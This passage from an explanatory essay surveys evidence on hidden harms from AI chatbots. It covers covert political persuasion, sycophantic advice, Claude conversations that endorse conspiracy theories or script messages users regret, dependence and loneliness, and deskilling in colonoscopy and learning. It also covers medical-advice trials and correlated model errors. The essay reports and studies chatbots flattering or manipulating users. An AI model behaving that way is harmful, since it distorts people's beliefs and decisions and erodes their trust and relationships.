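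The company could instead leave most users alone and argue openly with the 8% who ask about the election. If half of them use its chatbot and half of those do not yet support its side, that makes 2 million people. A 21-point shift would change 420,000 votes if the election were held on the day of the conversation, and perhaps 170,000 a month later if 40% of the effect remained. The open campaign would therefore change votes on the same order of magnitude as the covert one, but it would be much easier to detect. People rated the overt chatbot as far more biased than an ordinary one.

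### The experiment that would settle it

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) suggests that changing strongly held views may take many interactions, and that researchers may therefore need long-term studies. *Talk2AI* (2026) partly meets this need, with 770 Italian adults who each took part in four rounds of conversations with an AI, but that is still far less contact than daily use would involve.

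A decisive experiment would randomly assign regular users of a popular chatbot to receive either balanced or slightly slanted answers on several topics they raise themselves. Some people would get slanted answers for two months and others for a year, and researchers would survey everyone again six months after the slant ended. If a year changed opinions no more than two months did, the small shifts would not be accumulating. If a year changed them several times as much, and the change lasted, the eight-week result would have been falsely reassuring.

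Judging by the precision Velez and colleagues achieved with 2,566 people, the experiment would need about 37,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift in votes. Researchers would also have to mislead thousands of people for a year, which would be hard to justify on a subject that matters to them. They could use minor issues and warn participants in advance, as Velez and colleagues did, but people who expect persuasion may be harder to persuade.

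## Dependence, distorted judgment and loss of skill

The chatbot in the persuasion experiment had to insert opinions that nobody had asked for, but many people ask a chatbot for its opinion outright, for example on whether they were right to shout at their sister or what to text an ex. If the reply flatters them or makes the decision for them, they may misjudge the situation and still leave satisfied. If this happens often, they may start to rely on the chatbot or get worse at handling such situations without it.

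### How often Claude conversations could distort judgment

Sharma and colleagues looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant ones, such as pure coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It also summarized common patterns without identifying anyone.

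| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | A typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms that relatives or the government are conspiring against the user |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Claude calls a partner "toxic" and says the user must leave |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Claude scripts messages word for word, and the user returns for the next one |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which lowered the overall rates because it came up in about 40% of conversations.

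Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But there are only four levels, so a "severe" rating for a moderate case would still count as agreement. Small errors also matter more when severe cases are so rare. If Opus 4.5 wrongly gave one harmless conversation in 10,000 a severe rating for actions, these mistakes would account for more than half of the 1-in-6,000 figure. However, the first filter threw out about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would lower the figure.

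These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had ended relationships or confronted people over a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed it. Others had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no distorted value judgments in the main sample, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because someone who has adopted a chatbot's values has no reason to mention it.

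### Why ratings reveal some of these harms and hide others

The earlier finding that users rated potentially distorting conversations more highly comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It held whether the potential distortion affected beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The pattern reversed when users had apparently acted on a distorted value judgment or on Claude's script, and approval fell well below average. But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still approved more often than average. A company that relied on ratings might therefore learn about a text message that a user regretted sending, but not about a conspiracy theory that a user came to believe.

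The way the researchers identified these cases probably explains part of the reversal. They often identified distorted actions from the user's regret, and people who regret following advice seldom give it a thumbs-up. The researchers identified some false beliefs from comments of praise, such as "you've opened my eyes". Anthropic acknowledges that people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

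People's stated preferences also depend on what they are asked. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users chose between an original model's reply to a personal question and a retrained model's reply. They favoured the original model's reply when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery, they chose the retrained model's reply more often, though not clearly more than half the time.

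Sharma and colleagues found only limited evidence that training on approval makes the problem worse. They used 360 invented prompts, designed to lead Claude to take over the user's judgment, to test a model that scores replies for use in training. Picking the highest-scoring replies did not make this behaviour much more or less common, although the raw ratings suggest a greater danger.

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose over the year. The problem may be growing. But if better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will use the rating buttons to complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the conversations that are still rated.

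### What single conversations cannot show

Sharma and colleagues could not link one person's conversations to each other, so their rates give little indication of how many people are affected. Suppose each user has 500 conversations a year. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, users would average 0.38 conversations a year with severe potential to distort beliefs. If these conversations were spread randomly across users, about a third of users would have at least one a year. The same rate would result if 1% of users had about 38 each and everyone else had none, which would be a serious problem for a few people rather than a small risk for many.

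The study therefore can't test Sharma and colleagues' own argument that small distortions compound, because that would require following the same people for months. A single conversation also rarely shows what the user valued beforehand, or whether a friend would have called the partner "toxic" too.

### Experiments with flattering advice

Experiments can at least show whether flattery changes people's judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common flattery is. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against every poster, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

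The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. On seven-point scales, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, and the effects were larger. Telling people that a human had written the reply did not significantly change the effects.

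All of these measurements were taken right after one conversation or reply, and nobody checked who later apologised. In the imagined disputes, the flattering reply was compared with one telling the person they were in the wrong, as the forum had judged, so the gap reflects the effects of both flattery and criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In a test with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism may have produced some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked about different attitudes.

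Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on repeated flattery. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about decisions in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The flattered group ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. They also felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, which statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

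These effects are small, and most of them did not build up. The flattered group's greater readiness to ask the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted. Their sense that the chatbot understood them kept growing, but so did the neutral group's, more slowly. *LLMs as Oracles* reports that people increasingly turned to a flattering AI for answers about themselves over three weeks, but this trend did not differ significantly from those for other versions of the AI. Three weeks is short, though, and Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot forgot each conversation when it ended. A chatbot that remembers what users tell it about their lives might have a stronger effect.

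Offering people a choice of chatbots may not help much. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, but more likely to say it understood them best.

### Loneliness and dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who used the chatbot more ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

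This finding does not show that chatbots make people lonely, though it is often taken as evidence that they do. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, averaging from one to 28 minutes a day, and someone having a lonely month may talk to it more. The randomized comparisons gave mixed results. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic, but also less dependent. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to one was better or worse than not doing so.

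In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 services in their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group's mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

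Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the two-week group's answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If that explains the result, good answers from ChatGPT made people lonelier by replacing conversations with other people. The transcripts would contain no errors, and users wouldn't think to report conversations they never had.

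The evidence for this is still weak. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the others. Only 74% of the one-day group finished the main study, compared with 86% of the two-week group, which could have skewed the comparison despite the researchers' adjustments. The benefit was no larger for people who spent more time with AI each day, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use causes loneliness. It was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking others.

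The evidence on apps designed for companionship also conflicts. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. But the users had chosen the app themselves, and nearly two-thirds dropped out of the study. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Companion apps may be risky mainly for people who seek them out, and a trial that assigns the apps to volunteers would largely miss that risk.

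### Whether doctors get worse without AI

Loss of skill is easier to measure than loss of judgment, because researchers can take the AI away and see how people perform. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. It compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If lost skill caused the whole drop, about six in every 100 patients had a growth that the doctor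 missed but would previously have found. Those patients would not know, because their notes would look the same as those of someone with a healthy bowel.

But the study compared two periods, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a seasonal change, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop. For instance, once AI was available, doctors may have used it for certain patients, leaving fewer growths to find in the rest. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against attributing the drop to AI alone. Budzyń and colleagues later called their work hypothesis-generating.

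A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
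|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas, 0.69, is below that range, so the trial's size alone does not explain why it found no significant loss.

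The two studies measured slightly different things, and the Norwegian one had no comparison group either. Its experienced doctors did about 180 colonoscopies each with AI, which may be too few to change a habit built up over more than 1,000. Together, the studies leave it uncertain whether AI has made any experienced doctor worse at colonoscopy. The Norwegian trial also found no lasting benefit. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but almost none of that gain remained after it was turned off, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

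### People who are still learning

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who haven't yet learned the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher during practice than students who had only their books and notes, but 17% lower in an exam without AI. The students who had used the chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

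A second version of the chatbot gave hints instead of answers. Students who used it scored 127% better on practice problems and about as well as the others on the exam. The harm depended on how the chatbot helped. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were very successful.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar result among programmers. The researchers asked 52 people to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants who asked the assistant about concepts did much better than those who let it write everything, but they chose how to use it, so they may already have been keener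 to learn.

Both studies measured what people had learned over a short period. They don't show whether the students would have caught up later, or whether a programmer who relies on AI for years ends up less capable than one who does not.

### When losing a skill harms nobody

Hardly anyone minds losing the skill of long division. If a tool is always available and does the job at least as well, losing the ability to do it by hand does little harm and frees time for something else. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this argument in a letter about the Polish study. They call the change "skill reallocation" and suggest that doctors who spend less effort spotting growths may spend more on inspecting the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summarised one side of the debate as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

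The argument fails if doctors too often work without the tool. Suppose the Polish drop from 28.4% to 22.4% is real, and that doctors find adenomas in 32% of patients when they use AI. If they use it for 90% of patients, they will find adenomas in 31% overall (0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 22.4), which is better than the original 28.4%. If they use it for only half, the figure is 27.2%, and patients as a whole would have been better off without AI. Doctors must use AI for more than 62.5% of patients to improve on the original rate. Even then, patients whose doctor works without AI are worse off than before.

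It also fails if the person is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong AI suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists the most. A doctor who waits for the AI to mark a growth will miss whatever it misses. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. They add that current systems do not warn the doctor about parts of the bowel the camera has not shown. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were weakest at finding errors, a skill needed to supervise AI-written code.

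Comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it can hide a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if using AI has already weakened doctors' skills, the doctors working without it in a randomised trial will do worse than they once would have, making the AI look more useful than it is. van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice without it.

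The argument is weakest for personal judgment, because nobody can say whether the tool is reliable. A hospital can check an AI's marks against tissue samples, but there is no such test for whether someone should forgive their brother. A person who has always let a chatbot decide such questions may not know what they would have wanted without it.

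## Harm compared with search engines, human advisers and doing without

Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether they should forgive their brother might otherwise have asked a friend, read a forum or brooded about it alone. Whether AI adds harm overall depends on how its harms compare with those of each alternative, and on how many people give up each one to use AI.

### Adding up the alternatives

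Excess harm per user is a sum over everything people would have used instead of AI:

excess harm per user = sum over alternatives of [share of users who would have used it × (harm rate with AI − harm rate with that alternative)]

Suppose bad or missing medical advice injures 3% of the people who ask a chatbot, 5% of those who use a search engine, 1% of those who see a doctor and 4% of those who ask nobody. The same chatbot then arrives in two towns with different habits:

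| What users would have done without AI | Harm rate | Change with AI (percentage points) | Share in Town A | Share in Town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a search engine | 5% | −2 | 60% | 20% |
| Seen a doctor | 1% | +2 | 20% | 70% |
| Asked nobody | 4% | −1 | 20% | 10% |

In Town A, the sum is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = −1 percentage point, so the chatbot prevents a net 10 injuries per 1,000 users. In Town B, it is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.9 percentage points, so the chatbot causes a net nine injuries per 1,000 users.

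The harm rate for people who ask nobody is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the problem. Someone who ignores a lump may come to serious harm, but someone who ignores a cold will get better, and a chatbot that recommends a remedy can only make things worse. Chatbots are also free and always available, so people ask them questions they would never have taken to anyone else.

A real calculation would need a separate AI harm rate for each row. People who would have seen a doctor probably have more serious problems than people who would have searched the web, so a wrong answer could harm them more.

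### What people would use instead

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people recruited online. Of these, 98% used search engines for health information, 68% used health websites and 21% used chatbots. Of the 63 chatbot users, 48% had followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines, websites, forums or social media. If that holds more widely, comparing error rates alone would overstate the harm from chatbots relative to websites, because people follow chatbot advice less often. But chatbot users were also less likely to check what they read, and 63 people is a small sample.

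For some people, the alternative to AI is no help at all. In a survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, 19% of people who had turned to AI for health advice said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. Among those with incomes below $40,000, the figures were 32% and 25%. PBS reports that about four in ten users wanted help outside business hours. Many of them might have seen a doctor the next morning, so for them the fair comparison is with a doctor's advice a few hours later.

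These surveys suggest that the mix of alternatives varies a lot with age and income. They don't give the shares needed for the formula, because a person can lack both money and a doctor and still have used a search engine.

### A trial of chatbots against people's usual methods

The best direct comparison with what people do at home is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on what each patient should do, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

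The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient. Some got one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

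The control group did significantly better at naming a condition, with odds 1.76 times as high, although this implies that fewer than half of their answers included one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. Most people chose wrongly with or without a chatbot, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Users did not benefit from much of what the models knew. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and users were not very good at telling which were right. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

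On their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off" using online searches or their own judgment. The trial's results don't fully support this. Naming the condition is useful, but a patient with a brain haemorrhage needs to get to hospital to survive, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to that decision. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in either direction. Putting the result into the formula suggests an excess harm near zero for people who would otherwise have searched or guessed.

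The findings may not apply to newer models or to real patients. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would do better on medical tests, but doubt that this would necessarily help users, since the models they tested could already give most of the correct answers. The participants were healthy people working from a script. A real patient can answer a follow-up question about where it hurts and has a much stronger reason to get the decision right, but may be too frightened to think clearly.

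### Newer evidence from people with real symptoms

A later Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), avoids the second objection. It recruited 13,917 Fitbit app users who had symptoms of their own and randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average.

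Clinicians read the chatbot's conversations with 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional, then wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. The chatbot's list was significantly more likely to contain the reported diagnosis. The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they could not examine the patients or ask their own questions. Still, the finding suggests that the weak results in Bean and colleagues' trial came partly from leaving people to decide what to mention.

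Breda and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so their study doesn't show whether the chatbot did better than a search engine. They cite accuracies of only 20–40% for older online symptom checkers, but those figures come from other studies with different patients. They also scored the chatbot's list rather than what people concluded from it, and Bean and colleagues found that users often fail to pick the right answer from a list.

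The test in which ChatGPT Health underrated about half of the emergencies also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have judged urgency better without the tool. The people in Bean and colleagues' control group underestimated urgency too. John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA Health, responded to the result by calling for controlled trials to make sure "that the benefits outweigh the harms" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2026).

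*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search engine results are often fragmented and inconsistent, and can list severe but unlikely conditions first, which makes people anxious about their health.

### An AI check on clinicians in Nairobi

AI can also work alongside a human adviser. Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest, and an AI tool that double-checks her work prompted her to act on it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she told Michigan Public (2026). Without the tool, the baby would have gone home, and probably nobody would have recorded a mistake.

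The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a chain of clinics where patients mostly see clinical officers. These officers have three years of training and a supervised internship. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o and checks the notes as the clinician types. It shows a green light if it finds no problems, a yellow light if it has advice, and a red light that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

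*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

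*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same chain, which tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. The trial assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group.

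The trial's results are therefore consistent with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, and so is a large harm that shows up within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues did find that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, recorded an appropriate diagnosis more often and made better treatment plans.

AI feedback may improve a health worker's notes without improving care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this feedback at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined each patient, wrote a plan, and then revised it after feedback from an AI model. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the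 physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement.

Laboratory tests supported the physicians' judgment. The AI led health workers to skip some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that did come back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of real cases they found. Health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought them closer to the physician's plan. Penda's error counts also came from doctors reading notes, so they may overstate how much the tool improved care.

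### How often human advisers and programmers get it wrong

The Penda figures also show how often clinicians made errors without AI. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. If these were relative reductions of 16% and 13%, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in roughly 35% of the visits that doctors reviewed and a treatment error in about 55%.

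Hardly any of these errors led to a treatment failure that the later trial would have detected. Even if treatment errors were as common as before and caused every failure in the trial's control group, fewer than 4% of visits with such an error would have led to a failure within two weeks. Some of the "errors" were probably gaps in the notes, and many illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Two weeks is also too short to reveal the harm from missing diabetes. But errors were still far more common than injuries here, and if the same is true of chatbots, most of their wrong answers are harmless too.

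Physicians make mistakes, as do clinical officers in busy clinics. The American physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues scored lower than many AI systems working alone, even when the physicians had an AI system to help them. But the scoring rewarded thorough written plans, which suits AI systems better than busy doctors.

The evidence on lawyers is more limited. In the legal research test described earlier, they were less accurate on average than AI tools, but answering research questions with known answers is only part of a lawyer's job. Clients seldom pay a second lawyer to check the first one's work, so a lawyer's wrong opinion about a contract may stay hidden for as long as a chatbot's would.

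Human advisers don't set a very high standard either. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI answers about well-being with the top-voted replies on Reddit, and ranked the AI's higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. However, the experts judged how good the advice seemed, and nobody tested what happened when people acted on it. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so newer models don't always give better advice.

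Some security flaws introduced by human programmers have gone unreported for decades. Shellshock, a flaw in a program that runs typed commands on many computers, dated from 1989, and nobody reported it until 2014. AI coding tools are too new for their flaws to have gone unreported that long, so for now the fairest comparison is between the rates at which people and AI tools introduce flaws. In the *SWE-chat* data described earlier, code that people left to an AI had about four times as many new flaws per line as code they wrote alone.

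Many people who use these tools could not have written the program themselves. Without AI, the shopkeeper in the first section might have had no web form, and so no database for anyone to steal. Compared with doing without, all of the harm from the flaw is excess harm. But she would also have missed the sales that the form brought in, which the formula leaves out because it includes only harms.

### Why the error rates are hard to compare

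Human errors go unrecorded too, including many in hospitals. If researchers search hard for a chatbot's mistakes but count only the mistakes that doctors report, the chatbot will look worse than it is. The Penda research shows how much the method affects the result. In Korom and colleagues' study, patient safety reports contained no case in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. In the later trial, experts checked 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Unsafe advice doesn't always cause harm, but harm that nobody notices won't appear in a safety report.

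Professionals also work among people who catch their mistakes. Suppose a doctor prescribes the wrong dose 4% of the time, and pharmacists and nurses catch half of these errors. Suppose also that a chatbot suggests the wrong dose 3% of the time, and its users take that dose without anyone checking it. Then 2% of the doctor's patients take a wrong dose, compared with 3% of the chatbot's users, even though the doctor makes more errors. The chatbot could lead to fewer wrong doses than the doctor if its users still needed a prescription, because a doctor or pharmacist would then see the request.

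Even if a doctor and a chatbot cause harm equally often, licensing and insurance can leave their victims in very different positions. A doctor who keeps making dangerous mistakes can lose the right to practise, and the doctor's insurer may compensate an injured patient. A chatbot has no licence that can be revoked, and a user seeking compensation would have to prove what it wrote and that following it caused the injury.

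### When the same error reaches everyone

A million patients might take the same question to 1,000 different doctors. If each doctor independently has a 1% chance of holding some false belief about a drug, about 10 doctors will hold it, and they will misinform about 10,000 patients. If all the patients instead ask one chatbot that has a 1% chance of holding the same false belief, the expected number of misinformed patients is also 10,000. But there is a 99% chance that the chatbot misinforms nobody and a 1% chance that it misinforms all million.

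Such errors also weaken the value of a second opinion. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model made the same mistakes in forecasting. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.679, the result is about 1.4. Ten answers from one model were worth little more than one.

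Asking a different company's chatbot is a limited check, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

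Suppose two chatbots each answer 10% of medical questions wrongly, and that when the first is wrong, the second is wrong half the time. Both will be wrong on 5% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, a user who checks one against the other will get false confirmation on 3% of all questions. Two doctors who were each wrong on 10% of questions, independently of each other, would both be wrong on only 1%.

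This probably exaggerates the contrast with people. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that models may fail together because some questions are hard. Election upsets surprise human forecasters too, and doctors who learned from the same textbook share its mistakes. None of these studies measured how strongly doctors' errors are correlated. Chatbots' answers also vary, as they did for the two people with the imaginary brain haemorrhage. And Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies made better medical plans than one company's models reviewing their own work, so different companies' models share only some of their errors.

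A company can correct a chatbot's error for every user at once, whereas doctors who give wrong advice have to be found and corrected individually. But someone has to notice the chatbot's error first, and a patient whose friends have all received the same wrong answer has less reason to question it.

### Avoidable harm when the average is good

Even in Town A, where the chatbot prevents more injuries than it causes, 3% of its users get hurt. Suppose the company could cut this to 2% by making the chatbot ask a few questions before it answers. If it didn't, it could truthfully say that its product is safer than a search engine, but 10 in every 1,000 users would suffer injuries that it could have prevented. The comparison wouldn't excuse those injuries, just as a surgeon can't excuse leaving a sponge inside a patient by pointing out that other surgeons lose more patients.

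Comparing the chatbot with search engines helps a government decide whether to allow it, or a patient decide whether to use it. Judging whether the company has been careful enough requires comparing the chatbot with the safest one the company could reasonably have offered. The chatbot can cause less harm than a search engine and still cause more than that safer chatbot would have.

The example is fairly realistic, since Breda and colleagues improved accuracy mainly by changing the instructions that made the chatbot interview people. But safeguards can have drawbacks, and some users will not finish an interview. In the example, the risk of injury falls by one percentage point for each user who stays and rises by two for each who returns to a search engine. The change would still reduce injuries as long as fewer than a third of users left.

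## Follow-up studies that could reveal unseen harm

The example of the two towns used invented injury rates because nobody has measured the real ones. A follow-up study could measure them by checking what happened to people, code or documents some time after the AI interaction, so it can find harm that nobody recognised or reported. Researchers have already tried several designs, mostly in medicine, where records are good and injuries have named diagnoses.

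### Searching health records

Researchers can search psychiatric notes for harm that no patient ever reported. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched 10.7 million notes about all 53,974 people who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read each of these notes and discussed the doubtful ones. They judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 patients, the Danish patients mentioned earlier, most often by reinforcing delusions (11 patients).

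The search covered everyone who used the service, including people who would never join a study or think of blaming a chatbot. But it can't show how common the harm is. Reiter's figure of "less than 0.1%" comes from dividing the 38 cases by all 53,974 patients, which gives 0.07%. That total includes people who never used a chatbot, and the 38 cases leave out any that staff didn't write down. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots gives 30%, which is probably far too high, because staff have more reason to mention a chatbot when something has gone wrong.

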